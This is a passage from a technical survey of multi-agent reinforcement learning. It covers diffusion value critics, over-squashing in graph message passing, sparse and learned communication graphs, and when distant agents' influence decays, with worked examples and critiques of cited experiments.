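Rashwan and colleagues discount even the first reward, so their V is γ times the usual joint value. This factor does not change which policy is best.

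Taking one factor of Γ out of the sum gives a Bellman equation for the whole vector:

$$V_D(s)=\Gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[R^t+V_D(s^{t+1})\;\big|\;s^t=s\big]$$

If two candidate solutions differ, applying the right-hand side to both reduces the largest total difference to at most γ times its previous size. Repeated updates therefore converge to a single solution. A graph network with one output per agent can learn this solution with the usual temporal-difference method, using a separate target for each output. A critic that predicted V for every agent would generally miss these targets, so the identification problem disappears.

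Even with a fixed definition, the values may not measure contribution. The matrix Γ depends only on the graph and the discount, so agent 2 gets half of agent 3's immediate reward even if agent 2's action had no effect on it. Rewards in the distant future are split in the ratio 2:3:2 no matter which agent earns them, because the shares then depend only on how many links each agent has.

Diffusion values can even reward an action that harms the team. Suppose that on the last step of a task, agent 1 can raise its own reward by 1 while lowering agent 2's by 1.2, so the team's total falls by 0.2. Agent 1's diffusion value includes half of its own reward and a third of agent 2's, so before discounting it rises by 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. Training would push agent 1 towards this action, although its undiffused local value would fall. Rashwan and colleagues prove that the team value rises if at least one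 diffusion value rises and none falls, but here agent 3's diffusion value falls by 0.4. They acknowledge that learning from diffusion values does not guarantee the best team policy.

On some graphs, an individual agent's diffusion value grows with the team. In the paper's example, every agent has the same number of links, and with γ = 0.9 and constant rewards of 1, each diffusion value is 9 for a team of any size. But if one agent influences nine others and those nine influence only themselves, the central agent's value is about 83 and the others' are 0.8. The average is still 9, but the central agent's value grows in proportion to the size of the team.

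### Testing the diffusion critic

Rashwan and colleagues used the diffusion value as the critic in advantage actor-critic, a standard method that raises the probability of actions that turn out better than the critic predicted. They compared this method with versions that had the same policy network but used a different critic or no critic.

The first task has 5,000 firefighters and 10,000 homes. Each firefighter moves to one of the homes within reach. One firefighter lowers a home's fire level by 1, two or more put the fire out, and fires grow and spread at random. The team reward is the negative of the average fire level. For the local rewards, Rashwan and colleagues divided each home's fire level equally among the firefighters who could reach it.

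| What the critic predicts for each agent | Mean fire level (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Diffusion value | 2.637 |
| Rewards of the agents it directly influences, itself included | 2.713 |
| Its own rewards | 2.964 |
| The team reward | 2.983 |
| No critic | 3.01 |

The standard errors are at most 0.01. A critic for the team reward was hardly better than no critic, as expected when a single number guides 5,000 agents. The neighbourhood critic accounts for 0.27 of the 0.35 improvement over the team critic, so most of the benefit comes from counting nearby rewards. Diffusion reduces the fire level by a further 3%. The comparison leaves out the undiffused local value, so it does not test whether diffusion improves on that.

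The other tasks were graph colouring and two kinds of wireless power control. In the colouring task, each node receives a reward for every colour it uses and a penalty for every colour it shares with a neighbour. In the wireless tasks, the policy also learned which messages to send. Across more than 30 settings in total, the diffusion critic increased average reward by up to 11% over the other critics. The exact influence graph of the wireless tasks was too dense to use, so Rashwan and colleagues left out the links that arise from interference and energy use. The diffusion critic still did best, so it can tolerate some errors in the graph.

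Its lead in the colouring task was smaller on graphs with a few highly connected hubs, where a reward spreads over much of the team after only a few splits. If every agent influences every other, one split gives all agents equal shares, so every diffusion value equals V and the values again contain no information about individual contributions.

Policies trained with the diffusion critic to colour random graphs with 5,000 nodes did almost as well on graphs with 10,000, and did better there than policies trained with the other critics at every penalty level. Only the policy runs during such a test, so the result shows that the diffusion critic helped to train a policy that scales, but not whether the critic's own estimates would be accurate on the larger graphs. Each node also received a random number as its observation, like the random features in the previous section, which Rashwan and colleagues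 found improved performance significantly.

The method requires a known, fixed influence graph and, during training, every agent's local reward. Rewards and state changes must depend, at least approximately, only on neighbours in that graph. Repeated splitting also weakens the signal from distant agents, which can hurt performance when agents far apart must coordinate.

A team with only one shared reward would first have to learn how to divide it among its agents. Zohar and colleagues did this for teams of 15 agents, and their method learned the same policy as it did when given the true local rewards, but slightly later. However, many divisions can fit the same team reward, so diffusion values computed from a learned division would depend on which one training found.

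## What a sparse communication graph keeps out of the estimate

The diffusion values in the previous section deliberately give distant rewards less weight, but a sparse communication graph excludes distant observations from the estimate whether or not they matter. After k rounds of messages, an agent's receptive field covers only k edges, so part of what decides the outcome may lie outside it.

### The best estimate from what reaches an agent

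Let O_i^k be the histories of all agents within k edges of agent i, and let y be the quantity that agent i should predict. For any function f that the network might compute, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-f(O_i^k))^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y\mid O_i^k)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbb{E}[y\mid O_i^k]-f(O_i^k))^2\big]$$

Training can bring the second part to zero by making f equal the average outcome given what the agent has received. The first part does not depend on f, so neither a larger network nor more data can reduce it.

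In the Estimate Game, each agent guesses a target that depends on its own number and its neighbours' numbers. Without messages, an agent cannot account for a large part of the target's variance. If an agent has one neighbour and we ignore the clipping of the targets, the agent's own number contributes 0.030 to the variance and the neighbour's number contributes 0.163, which is 84% of the total. After one round of messages, the agent can account for all of the variance.

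Another round can never raise the first part, because the agent could ignore the new information. A round lowers it less when the agent could already infer much of that information. For example, a traffic light can partly infer the traffic two junctions upstream from the growth of its own queue, but an agent that needs the result of a distant coin flip has nothing to infer it from.

### Six agents in a line

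The team's estimate can be better than any single agent's. In the earlier example of two distant traffic lights, a plain sum gave the exact joint value even though each light saw only its own queue. Estimating the joint value becomes difficult when the effect of one observation depends on another.

When the mixer is a sum, two agents' observations can interact only inside a q_i that receives both. Any other q_i has a mixed difference of zero in those two observations, so it contributes nothing to the interaction. Since each q_i receives observations only from agents within k edges of agent i, two agents' observations can interact only if the agents are at most 2k edges apart.

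Di Giovanni, Rusch and colleagues (2023), in *How does over-squashing affect the power of GNNs?*, state the same limit with derivatives. They measure how strongly a network mixes two nodes' features by the second derivative of its output with respect to both, and find that it is zero when twice the number of rounds is less than the distance between the nodes. They assume that the network takes a sum, mean or maximum over the nodes and then applies one linear layer to produce the output. For a maximum, the result is weaker than it looks, because the second derivative of max(x, y) with respect to x and y is zero wherever it exists, even though the effect of x depends on y.

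Suppose six agents stand in a line, and only the two at the ends observe anything. Agent 1 sees a sign s_1 and agent 6 sees a sign s_6, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the joint value is V = s_1 s_6. The ends are five edges apart, so a sum of per-agent terms can represent V only if the number of message-passing rounds k satisfies 2k ≥ 5, which means at least three rounds.

| Rounds | Agents that receive s_1 | Agents that receive s_6 | Agents that receive both | Squared error of the best sum |
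|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2 | 5–6 | none | 1 |
| 2 | 1–3 | 4–6 | none | 1 |
| 3 | 1–4 | 3–6 | 3, 4 | 0 |
| 5 | all | all | all | 0 |

With one or two rounds, the best sum predicts 0 in every case and explains none of the variance. With three rounds, agent 3 can output the product while the others output 0.

An unrestricted nonlinear function of the sum can compute V without any messages. If q_1 = s_1, q_6 = s_6 and the other values are 0, the total T is 2, 0 or −2, and T²/2 − 1 equals V in each case. PLATO's critic averages the node vectors and passes the result through a further network, so it can compute V this way.

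One or two rounds are again too few if the estimate must be a monotone function of the total T. After one or two rounds, each q_i depends on at most one of the signs, so T = f(s_1) + g(s_6). The estimate therefore ranks the two values of s_1 in the same order for every value of s_6. The true order reverses when s_6 changes, so no exact fit exists, as in the matching game.

A monotone mixer that treats the agents separately is less restricted. After one round agent 2 also knows s_1 and agent 5 also knows s_6. Let q_1 = s_1, q_2 = −s_1, q_5 = −s_6 and q_6 = s_6. Then

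$$\max(0,\,q_1+q_6)+\max(0,\,q_2+q_5)-1$$

never falls when any of these values rises, and it equals V in all four cases. Kortvelesy and Prorok's mixer can do something similar if its inner network turns each value into a vector. QMIX's mixer has an even easier way out, because it may read both signs from the state during training.

None of this helps an agent that has to act on the product, just as no mixer could help agent 2 name the coin. For example, if agent 1 should pull a lever only when the signs agree, it needs five rounds to do better than chance.

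### Signals that arrive too weak to use

Even when there are enough rounds, a distant observation may hardly affect the result. The usual measure is sensitivity, the size of the derivative (Jacobian) of agent i's final vector with respect to agent j's starting vector. Kormann, Doerr and Lutzeyer (2026), in *Position*, restate a bound on it from earlier work:

$$\Big\|\frac{\partial x_i^{(k)}}{\partial x_j^{(0)}}\Big\|\;\le\;(c\,w\,p)^k\,\big(\tilde A^k\big)_{ij}$$

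The first factor depends on the network, where c limits the slope of the activation function, w is the largest weight and p is the length of the vectors. The second factor comes from Ã, the graph's matrix of edges, which includes a link from each agent to itself and is scaled so that well-connected agents do not dominate. The (i, j) entry of Ã^k sums the weights of all k-step routes between agents i and j.

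Each agent on the six-agent line repeatedly replaces its number with the average of its own and its neighbours' numbers. The table shows how much of the result comes from agent 6's starting number.

| Rounds | Share in agent 1's number | Share in agent 6's number |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6% | 27.8% |
| 10 | 5.1% | 20.1% |
| Very many | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The signal arrives within five rounds of message passing, but it is very weak. More rounds strengthen it but also make all the agents' numbers alike, an effect called over-smoothing. Learned weights can amplify a weak signal, but they may also amplify everything mixed in with it.

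Branching makes information from distant agents even harder to preserve. Suppose an agent sits at the root of a tree with 2^r agents at distance r. If every agent averages what the two below it send, an agent at distance 5 contributes 1/32 of the root's average, and one at distance 10 contributes 1/1,024. The vectors also have limited capacity. QGNN uses vectors of 64 numbers, which hold 2,048 bits at 32 bits per number. That is enough for one yes-or-no observation from every agent at distance 11, but from only half the agents at distance 12. Tree Neighbors-Match, the standard test of over-squashing, also uses a tree. *Short-Range Oversquashing* (2025) illustrates a version in which information has to travel from the leaves to a target node.

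How much this matters depends on what information the root needs. If it needs only the number of agents at distance 12 that observed "yes", 13 bits are enough.

Squashing can also occur between direct neighbours. Suppose a team consists of two groups of five agents, with links between all members of a group and a single link joining the groups. Everything one group knows about the other has to cross that link. Attali and colleagues survey several ways to detect such bottlenecks:

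- Curvature compares the neighbourhoods at the two ends of an edge. By the balanced Forman formula, the joining link has a curvature of −1.2, while a link between two agents that are not at the join has 1.25. Strongly negative values mark bottlenecks.
- Commute time is the expected number of steps a random walk takes from one agent to another and back. It is 42 for the two agents at the join and 16.8 for two other members of the same group.
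- Effective resistance treats every edge as an electrical resistor. It is proportional to commute time on a given graph, and takes all routes between two agents into account.

Adding one more link between the groups, from a different agent on each side, lowers the commute time across the join from 42 to about 28.

Di Giovanni and colleagues proved that if a network's weights are bounded and the target needs a strong enough interaction between two nodes, the number of rounds must grow with the commute time between them. They tested this on 12,000 molecule graphs in which every node had the feature 0 except two, which had random numbers x and y. The network had to output tanh(x + y). With the number of rounds fixed at 11, the error grew with the commute time between those two nodes.

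In a second test the nodes were at most 14 edges apart, so seven rounds were enough for their signals to meet. But one of the four types of network did best with 16 rounds and the other three with 32. The error on the training data followed the same pattern, so poor generalisation does not explain why more rounds helped. A small ordinary network that received x and y directly had a relative error of about 0.0005, compared with 0.004 to 0.024 for the graph networks, so the function itself was not hard to learn.

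### How far the graph is to blame

If the graph causes the loss, one remedy is to pass messages on a different graph. Rewiring adds or removes edges, either once before training or repeatedly during it. In *Effective Resistance Rewiring*, Miquel-Oliver, Gil-Sorribes and colleagues (2026) consider topology the main cause of over-squashing. Their method repeatedly links the two nodes with the highest effective resistance between them and removes the edge with the lowest, provided that the graph stays connected. In the team of two groups, it would first link two agents that are not at the join.

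In one study, rewiring the graph improved the flow of information but could make the nodes' vectors alike sooner in deep networks. Results improved when rewiring was combined with PairNorm, which keeps the vectors a certain distance apart on average.

Kormann and colleagues doubt that over-squashing limits accuracy in most applications. They tried three rewiring methods on common benchmarks, with 2 to 64 rounds. On five of seven node-classification datasets, the best accuracy with rewiring was always within two percentage points of the best without it. Almost every network, rewired or not, did best on all seven with only two rounds. They argue that the relevant information is usually nearby and that most tasks do not require a network to consider a whole neighbourhood jointly.

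Their results on whole graphs vary more. On one protein dataset, two of the three methods raised the best accuracy from 66.5% to about 73%. On another, two of them lowered it from 60.6% to about 50%. Rewiring clearly had effects, but they were not consistent gains.

The two sides mostly tested different things. Di Giovanni and colleagues built a task that requires a distant interaction, and the graph mattered a great deal. Kormann and colleagues used datasets in which distant interactions may contribute little, so better transmission may have had little useful information to carry. Neither result settles the question for a team, because the team's joint value may or may not depend on distant agents.

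Researchers also disagree about depth. Di Giovanni and colleagues found that making networks much deeper eased over-squashing, but warn that gradients eventually vanish, which is a training problem rather than a graph problem. Sensitivity in a trained network reflects both the graph and vanishing gradients. *Over-Squashing in GNNs and Causal Inference of Rewiring Strategies* (2025) tries to separate the two by using the rate at which sensitivity decays as rounds are added. This measure depends only on the graph and the number of rounds.

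A team's graph is easy to rewire in a critic or mixer, but a new edge between acting agents needs a working communication link, or other agents that can relay the messages within the same time step.

### Shorter communication range in StarCraft

Kortvelesy and Prorok tested sparse communication directly on the StarCraft map described earlier, letting units exchange messages only within a given distance of each other. They compared QGNN, which uses two rounds of messages, with QMIX-Att-Graph, which uses a single layer of attention on the same graph.

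| Communication | QGNN | Single-layer attention |
|---|---|---|
| Between all units | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Range 16 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| None (best of VDN, QMIX and GraphMIX) | 0.49 | 0.49 |

As the range shrank towards zero, QGNN's win rate approached QMIX's. This is consistent with the conditional average, since without links, agents under both methods choose actions from their own histories. Cutting communication from full to range 16 lowered the win rate by 0.05 for QGNN and 0.26 for attention. QGNN could recover some of the missing information because a second round of communication lets a unit in the middle relay information between two units too far apart to communicate directly.

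Reach alone cannot explain the results, because QGNN with a range of 4 did about as well as single-layer attention with a range of 16, even though two rounds at range 4 cover a distance of at most 8. The methods also differ in how they compute messages and in their mixers, and the test does not separate these factors. It covers only one map with eleven units, so it is weak evidence about large teams whose members are many hops apart.

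### Messages carried over time

Agents with memory don't have to complete all the rounds before they act. They can exchange one round of messages per time step, store what they received and pass it on at the next step. Information can then travel any distance, but it arrives late. With k rounds per step, an agent's information about a teammate d edges away is ⌈d/k⌉ − 1 steps old, where the brackets mean rounding up.

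On the six-agent line with one round per step, agent 1 has the value of s_6 from four steps earlier. If the signs never change, this delay affects the team only during the first four steps. If each sign flips with probability 0.01 at every step, agent 1 can infer the current s_6 correctly 96% of the time. With a flip probability of 0.1, that falls to 70%. Two rounds per step would shorten the delay to two steps and raise the 70% accuracy to 82%. The hard limit still applies, but observations are delayed rather than missing.

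The delay does less harm when the agents influence each other just as slowly. If influence spreads by at most one edge per step, as Rashwan and colleagues assume, and messages travel along the same edges at the same speed, an agent receives information about a distant disturbance no later than the disturbance affects it. Earlier information would still help in estimating value, because the estimate depends on predicting those effects.

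### Learning which messages to send

A designer may also want a sparse graph because messages are expensive. In the wireless tasks that Rashwan and colleagues used to test the Diffusion Value Function, the power a transmitter spends on messages adds to the interference at nearby receivers. Their policy network, the Learned DropEdge GNN, decides at every step which neighbours to contact:

1. Each agent combines its observation with its memory into a vector.
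2. For each neighbour, it computes a probability from this vector and a separate memory of that link, and sends a message with that probability.
3. One round of message passing runs over the links that the agents have chosen.
4. Gated recurrent units update the memories, and the agent chooses its transmission power.

Because step 4 stores what arrived, later messages can pass it on, so the network also carries information over time.

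| Messages | Service quality | Energy efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 0.32 | 3.0 |
| To every neighbour | 0.30 | 2.7 |
| None | 0.27 | 2.4 |

The rewards are averages over several message costs, and higher is better. Agents that sent every message earned 0.30, more than agents that never communicated, and agents that chose when to communicate earned 0.32. Since every message lowers some agent's reward, this last gain may come entirely from saved power, so it is not evidence that the agents estimated anything better with fewer messages. Learning when to communicate also required a good training signal. When Rashwan and colleagues trained the same policy without a critic, its service quality was 0.26, slightly below that of agents that never communicated.

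ACTS, the system in *Learning Who Talks to Whom* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), chooses links for teams of language models, as Agent Q-Mix does. It gives every agent a role and computes how relevant each teammate is to that agent. An agent can then address only highly relevant teammates. A monotone mixer weights each agent's value according to its current incoming and outgoing links.

With teams of three on nine benchmarks, ACTS was more accurate than Agent Q-Mix by 3.2 percentage points with one underlying model and 6.2 points with another, and it used about 15% and 14% fewer tokens, respectively. The sparse graph limits the text that the language models exchange. The small network that chooses the links combines the internal states of all three agents, linked or not, so the limits on sparse message passing do not restrict its value estimates in the same way.

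### Graphs proposed by language models

Learning a graph from rewards takes a lot of experience. In *Do LLM-derived graph priors improve multi-agent coordination?*, Gupta, Kannan and Prasanna (2026) instead get the graph from a small language model. At the start of each episode, the model takes a short description of what every agent observes and returns a number between 0 and 1 for each pair of agents. A graph network uses these numbers as weights in two rounds of message passing, and QMIX's mixer combines the resulting values.

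| Final reward (higher is better) | Proposed graph | QMIX | DCG | DICG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | −8.3 | −12.8 | −8.6 | −10.2 |
| Speaker-Listener | −16.9 | −18.6 | −21.2 | −23.2 |
| Reference | −34.4 | −29.9 | −28.2 | −35.1 |
| Adversary | 62.9 | 6.4 | 38.8 | 34.3 |

The method did best on three tasks. On Reference, the paper's text ranks it second, but both DCG and QMIX beat it. Speaker-Listener and Reference have only two agents, so the language model has just one pair to judge. The method rescales each agent's weights to add up to 1, so if the model puts zeros on the diagonal, any positive weight it gives that pair becomes 1. The results on those two tasks are therefore weak evidence about whether the model chose good links.

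The results on Push are better evidence that the weights matter. With the same learning method, graphs from five language models led to rewards between −19.0 and −8.3. The lowest of these is below the reward of every method without a proposed graph, so a bad graph can hurt performance. On Adversary, the five models' graphs led to similar rewards, from 59.6 to 62.9. Gupta and colleagues did not test a graph with equal weights for all pairs, so the large gain over QMIX on Adversary could come from sharing observations rather than from the weights.

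### When fewer links help

Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2026) prove in *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* that knowing the earlier messages as well as the earlier observations cannot increase the uncertainty about the next observation. But they warn that unsuitable messages can overload the learning network and make the agents perform worse. The proof concerns the best possible prediction, while a network has to learn its prediction from limited data.

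In a linear fit to N independent samples whose target has noise variance σ², each irrelevant input adds roughly σ²/N to the squared error. Twenty irrelevant teammates that send ten numbers each add 200 inputs. With σ² = 1, those inputs add about 0.1 to the error after 2,000 samples and 0.001 after 200,000. A link is worth having if it removes more variance than it adds in this way. Team rewards are noisy, so σ² can be large, and weakly relevant links may improve the estimate only after many samples.

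Pina and colleagues try to make the messages more useful. During training, a second network predicts each agent's next observation from earlier messages and observations, and its prediction error is part of the loss.

Plain averaging also dilutes useful messages, and more data does not fix this. If only one of ten neighbours matters, its message makes up a tenth of the average and the other nine add noise. Dropping the links to those nine solves the problem, and attention can too if it learns to give them little weight.

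In *Effects of Random Edge-Dropping on Over-Squashing in Graph Neural Networks*, Singh, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied DropEdge, which removes each link at random with probability q in every round of training. On average, this gives a node's own features more weight and its neighbours' less. By their formula, DropEdge with q = 0.5 cuts agent 6's share in agent 1's number from 0.6% to 0.05% on the six-agent line with five rounds of averaging.

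In experiments by Singh and colleagues, higher values of q tended to raise accuracy on two citation networks and lower it on three other graphs. They attribute the difference to how far away the useful information is in each task, because dropping links keeps the network from using distant nodes, which helps when the answer lies nearby. However, they classified the tasks by whether linked nodes usually share a label and did not measure how far away the useful information was.

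## When distant agents can be ignored

Dropping links does no harm when an agent needs only nearby information. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* (Qu, Wierman and Li, 2019) proves how quickly the importance of other agents fades with distance for one class of tasks. In these tasks, each agent in a network has its own state, chooses its action using that state alone and earns its own reward r_i. Its next state depends only on its own action and on the current states of itself and its neighbours, so influence travels at most one edge per step. The team reward is the average of the r_i.

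### The exponential decay property

Let Q_i be the expected discounted sum of agent i's own rewards. The joint value is the average of the Q_i. Each Q_i can depend on every agent's starting state and action. Now take two situations, (s, a) and (s′, a′), that agree on everything within k edges of agent i and may differ everywhere else. The exponential decay property holds if there are constants c and ρ, with ρ below 1, such that for every agent, policy and k

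$$|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s',a')|\le c\,\rho^{k+1}$$

Discounting alone is enough to guarantee this. Agent i's reward at step t can depend only on what the agents within t edges were doing at the start, so both situations give the same expected rewards up to step k. If rewards lie between 0 and r̄, each later expected reward differs by at most r̄, and the total difference is at most

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\bar r=\frac{\bar r}{1-\gamma}\,\gamma^{k+1}$$

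So c = r̄/(1 − γ) and ρ = γ, the same constants that Qu, Wierman and Li give. They state only an upper bound on the rewards in their lemma, but the result also requires the lower bound of 0 that they assume elsewhere. If rewards can range from −r̄ to r̄, c doubles.

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, local values lie between 0 and 10, and c = 10. Guaranteeing a difference below 0.1 requires 0.9^(k+1) < 0.01, so k must be at least 43. With ρ = 0.5 and the same c, 6 hops are enough.

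Without further assumptions, the discount-based bound cannot be improved. Suppose that in a long line of agents, each agent copies its right-hand neighbour's state at each step, and agent 1 earns 1 whenever its state is 1. Changing every state beyond k hops from 0 to 1 adds γ^(k+1) + γ^(k+2) + ... to agent 1's value. This sum approaches the bound as the line gets longer.

When the property holds, a truncated value can replace Q_i. It averages Q_i over the states and actions of agents more than k edges away, so it depends only on those of agents within k edges, and its error is at most cρ^(k+1). The average of all the truncated values approximates the joint value with the same error bound. A graph critic that receives the agents' actions and runs k rounds of messages along the influence graph could therefore reach this accuracy on a network of any size, if it can distinguish agents whose values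 differ.

### The price of a larger neighbourhood

Learning the truncated values from experience weakens the guarantee. Even with unlimited data, the bound Qu and colleagues prove for temporal-difference learning is larger by a factor of 2/(1 − γ)², which is 200 for γ = 0.9.

| ρ, with c = 10 and γ = 0.9 | Hops for exact truncated values | Agents within that distance on a square grid | Hops for learned values |
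|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 43 | 3,785 | 93 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 85 | 14 |

A table of values soon becomes impractical as the neighbourhood grows. If every agent has two states and two actions, a neighbourhood reaching six hops each way along a line contains 13 agents, which have 4^13, or about 67 million, state-action combinations. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL*, replace the table with a weighted sum of a fixed number of features and split the critic's error into two parts. One part comes from ignoring distant agents and shrinks like ρ^(k+1). The other comes from approximating the table with features, and it may grow with k because the same number of features has to describe more agents. A smaller neighbourhood can therefore give a more accurate critic, even though it leaves out more information.

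In practice, small neighbourhoods can do much better than the guarantee. Qu, Wierman and Li tested a line of eight agents with γ = 0.7, in which only agent 1 earns rewards and each agent's state depends partly on its right-hand neighbour. Their curves show little improvement beyond k = 1, although the discount-based bound at k = 1 is 1.63 on a scale from 0 to 3.33, because agents in this task influence each other weakly. When all agents take their best action, a neighbour's state changes the probability of an agent's next state by only 0.2 on all but the last link. Each extra hop therefore multiplies a distant agent's effect by 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, rather than 0.7. In a wireless task on a 6 × 6 grid of users, increasing k from 0 to 1 clearly helped, but increasing it to 2 added little.

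Influence travels faster when agents act on messages. If an agent's action depends on states up to two hops away, as in a network with two rounds of messages, a change can spread three hops in one step. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Policy Optimization for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Continuous State-Action Spaces*, use the same argument about finite speed to derive a decay rate of γ^(1/(m+1)) for policies that depend on states up to m hops away. In the example with γ = 0.9, two rounds of messages increase the distance from 43 hops to 129.

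### Weak interactions

A better rate requires a limit on how strongly agents affect each other. Qu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward*, define C_ij as the most that a change in agent j's current state can shift the probabilities of agent i's next state. For j = i, the change may also be in the agent's own action. If the sum of C_ij over all j is at most σ < 1 for every agent i, an effect shrinks by a factor of σ per step. With discounting, the decay property then holds with ρ = γσ and c = r̄/(1 − γσ).

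In an epidemic, for example, each infected neighbour infects a healthy agent with probability β at each step, and an infected agent recovers with probability δ. If δ ≤ 0.5 and control measures stay fixed, C_ij = β for neighbours and C_ii = 1 − δ. On a line with β = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, the strengths sum to 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.7. With γ = 0.9, this gives ρ = 0.63 and c = 2.7, so 7 hops, down from 43, guarantee an error below 0.1.

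The condition fails in many ordinary tasks. If an agent's own action fully determines its next state, C_ii is already 1, so the condition allows no influence from neighbours. Qu, Wierman and Li acknowledge that the assumption may be restrictive.

Without discounting, there is no guarantee that distant agents can be ignored. The average-reward paper argues this by encoding graph colouring, which is believed to have no fast general method, as a team task in which agents choose colours and earn 1 for differing from all their neighbours. This shows that finding the best policy is hard, but not that distant agents matter, because the policies in the encoding ignore the state and each agent's value therefore depends only on its direct neighbours. The line of copying agents is a counterexample, because without discounting, the state of an agent a hundred hops away changes agent 1's value as much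 as a direct neighbour's state does.

### Local rewards and shared rewards

These guarantees all concern the value of an agent's own rewards, but they also help a team that wants to maximise the average reward. Each agent can adjust its policy using only the truncated values of every agent within k hops. Qu, Wierman and Li show that the resulting error in the policy gradient is also proportional to ρ^(k+1). This training requires measuring each agent's reward separately. It also leads only to a policy that small changes cannot improve, so the agents can get stuck on a worse joint action, as in the three-action game.

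The argument fails at its first step when the reward depends jointly on every agent. Suppose the team earns a bonus whenever nobody in the network is infected. One infection anywhere removes the bonus immediately, before its effects can spread through the network. The bonus is not a sum of local rewards, so no truncated value with a small k can predict it, even if the disease hardly spreads. The six-agent line in the previous section, with its joint value s_1 s_6, is another example.

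### Outbreaks that do not fade

Sinha, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2025), in *Transformer-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Long-Range Interactions*, examine systems in which a local disturbance grows. They approximate the epidemic by treating the neighbours' infections as independent. If p_i is the probability that agent i is infected, its next value is

$$p_i'=(1-\delta)\,p_i+(1-p_i)\Big[1-\prod_{j\in N(i)}(1-\beta p_j)\Big]\;\approx\;(1-\delta)\,p_i+\beta\sum_{j\in N(i)}p_j$$

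The approximation on the right holds while infections are rare. It multiplies the list of probabilities by the matrix J = (1 − δ)I + βA, where A records the edges. The spectral radius of J, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is the factor by which the fastest-growing pattern of infection changes per step. Small outbreaks die out in this model if the spectral radius is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. If β = 0.1, δ = 0.5 and every agent has two neighbours, the spectral radius is 0.5 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.7. With ten neighbours each, it is 1.5.

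In the epidemic example, J is the same matrix as C. The condition on C limits each row sum, and the largest row sum is at least the spectral radius. The proof in the average-reward paper bounds an effect after t steps by entries of C^t, which shrink as t grows if the spectral radius is below 1. For this epidemic, a spectral radius below 1 therefore guarantees that influence fades in the actual random process as well as in the approximation. Above 1, the bound from C no longer provides this guarantee.

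Sinha and colleagues simulated epidemics on 500 random networks of 500 nodes each, with β = 0.1 and δ = 0.5. They varied the link density, kept one node permanently infected and counted infections over 50 steps. Both the number of infections and the distance they reached rose strongly with the spectral radius. Infections spread much further from nodes with high eigenvector centrality, a score that is high for nodes with well-connected neighbours. They present these results as plots and give no numerical correlation.

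In sparse networks, part of the contrast between starting nodes arises because the design compares connected nodes with isolated ones. The low-centrality starting node came from the ten least central nodes. In a random network with an average of three links per node, about 25 of the 500 nodes have no links, so an infection that starts at one of those ten cannot spread.

For discounted local rewards, exponential decay technically holds even in long-range outbreaks, which Sinha and colleagues describe as cases where it does not. The disease still crosses only one edge per step, so the bound with ρ = γ applies however fast the outbreak grows. But the bound is too weak to be useful. In a random network of 500 nodes with ten links each, nearly all nodes are within a few hops of each other, while the guarantee requires a neighbourhood of 43 hops for γ = 0.9 and 687 for γ = 0.99, which would include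 everyone.

Whether distant agents matter also depends on the policy. For their main experiments, Sinha and colleagues trained on a tree-shaped network of 50 nodes with β = 0.25 and δ = 0.15, which has a spectral radius of 1.71 without control measures. Full control cuts transmission by 90%, and if every agent used it, the spectral radius would fall to about 0.94. A critic may therefore need information from the whole network to evaluate a lax policy, but a smaller neighbourhood would be enough for a policy that contains every outbreak.

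### Global attention in place of more rounds

Running more rounds of messages would reach distant nodes but would expose their signals to over-squashing. Sinha and colleagues instead let every node attend directly to every other. The critic in their method, STACCA, computes V in four steps:

1. A small network encodes each node's infection status, control level and number of links.
2. Graph attention layers pass messages along the edges.
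3. A transformer lets all pairs of nodes exchange information, wherever they are in the network.
4. A weighted average combines the node vectors, and a final network turns the result into one number.

Step 2 is necessary because the transformer does not receive the edges. Without this step, its only information about them would be the number of links each node has. Step 3 compares every node with every node, which requires 2,500 scores for 50 nodes and a million for 1,000.

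Each agent's policy is a similar but separate network that receives information only from the agent's direct neighbourhood. Global attention therefore cannot warn distant agents before an outbreak arrives while they are acting, which is the reason Sinha and colleagues give for using it. It can only help the agents learn better local rules.

The experiments compared three critics on two tasks. In the epidemic task, agents pay for control measures that slow the infection. In the rumour task, they pay for advertising that spreads information, and its effect weakens as the share of informed agents in the whole network rises. The critic without a graph led to the worst policies. The critic with graph attention alone did better, and adding the transformer helped further, more clearly in the rumour task. These results appear only as learning curves, so the size of each gain is hard to state.

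The experiment does not test the spectral-radius explanation, because both tasks used the same highly unstable network. Both tasks also give other reasons to consider the whole network. The epidemic reward includes a steep penalty when total infections approach a threshold and a bonus of 3 per step when nobody is infected, so it couples all agents even if the disease spreads slowly. In the rumour task, the share of informed agents directly affects transmission everywhere, though an average over nodes could supply that share without attention between pairs. Comparing networks with spectral radii below and above 1, using a sum of local rewards, would show whether global attention is useful because outbreaks grow.

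### Separating the critic from the training signal

STACCA also uses the critic's estimates to calculate a separate signal for training each agent's policy. The usual method gives all 50 agents the same signal, based on how well the whole team did. For each agent, STACCA keeps the teammates' actions fixed, simulates one step for each of the agent's three possible actions and uses the critic to estimate the value of each resulting state. The signal is the value for the chosen action minus the average over all three, weighted by the policy's probabilities. If lowering, keeping and raising control lead to values of 9.7, 10.0 and 10.3 and are equally likely, an agent that raises control gets +0.3.

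STACCA then rescales these signals at every step by subtracting the average over agents and dividing by the standard deviation. This enlarges small differences between agents but can also change a signal's sign. For example, signals of 0.3 and 0.1 for two agents become +1 and −1, so training discourages the second agent's choice even though it was better than that agent's average. Sinha and colleagues also add a small bonus that grows during training, which may partly offset this effect.

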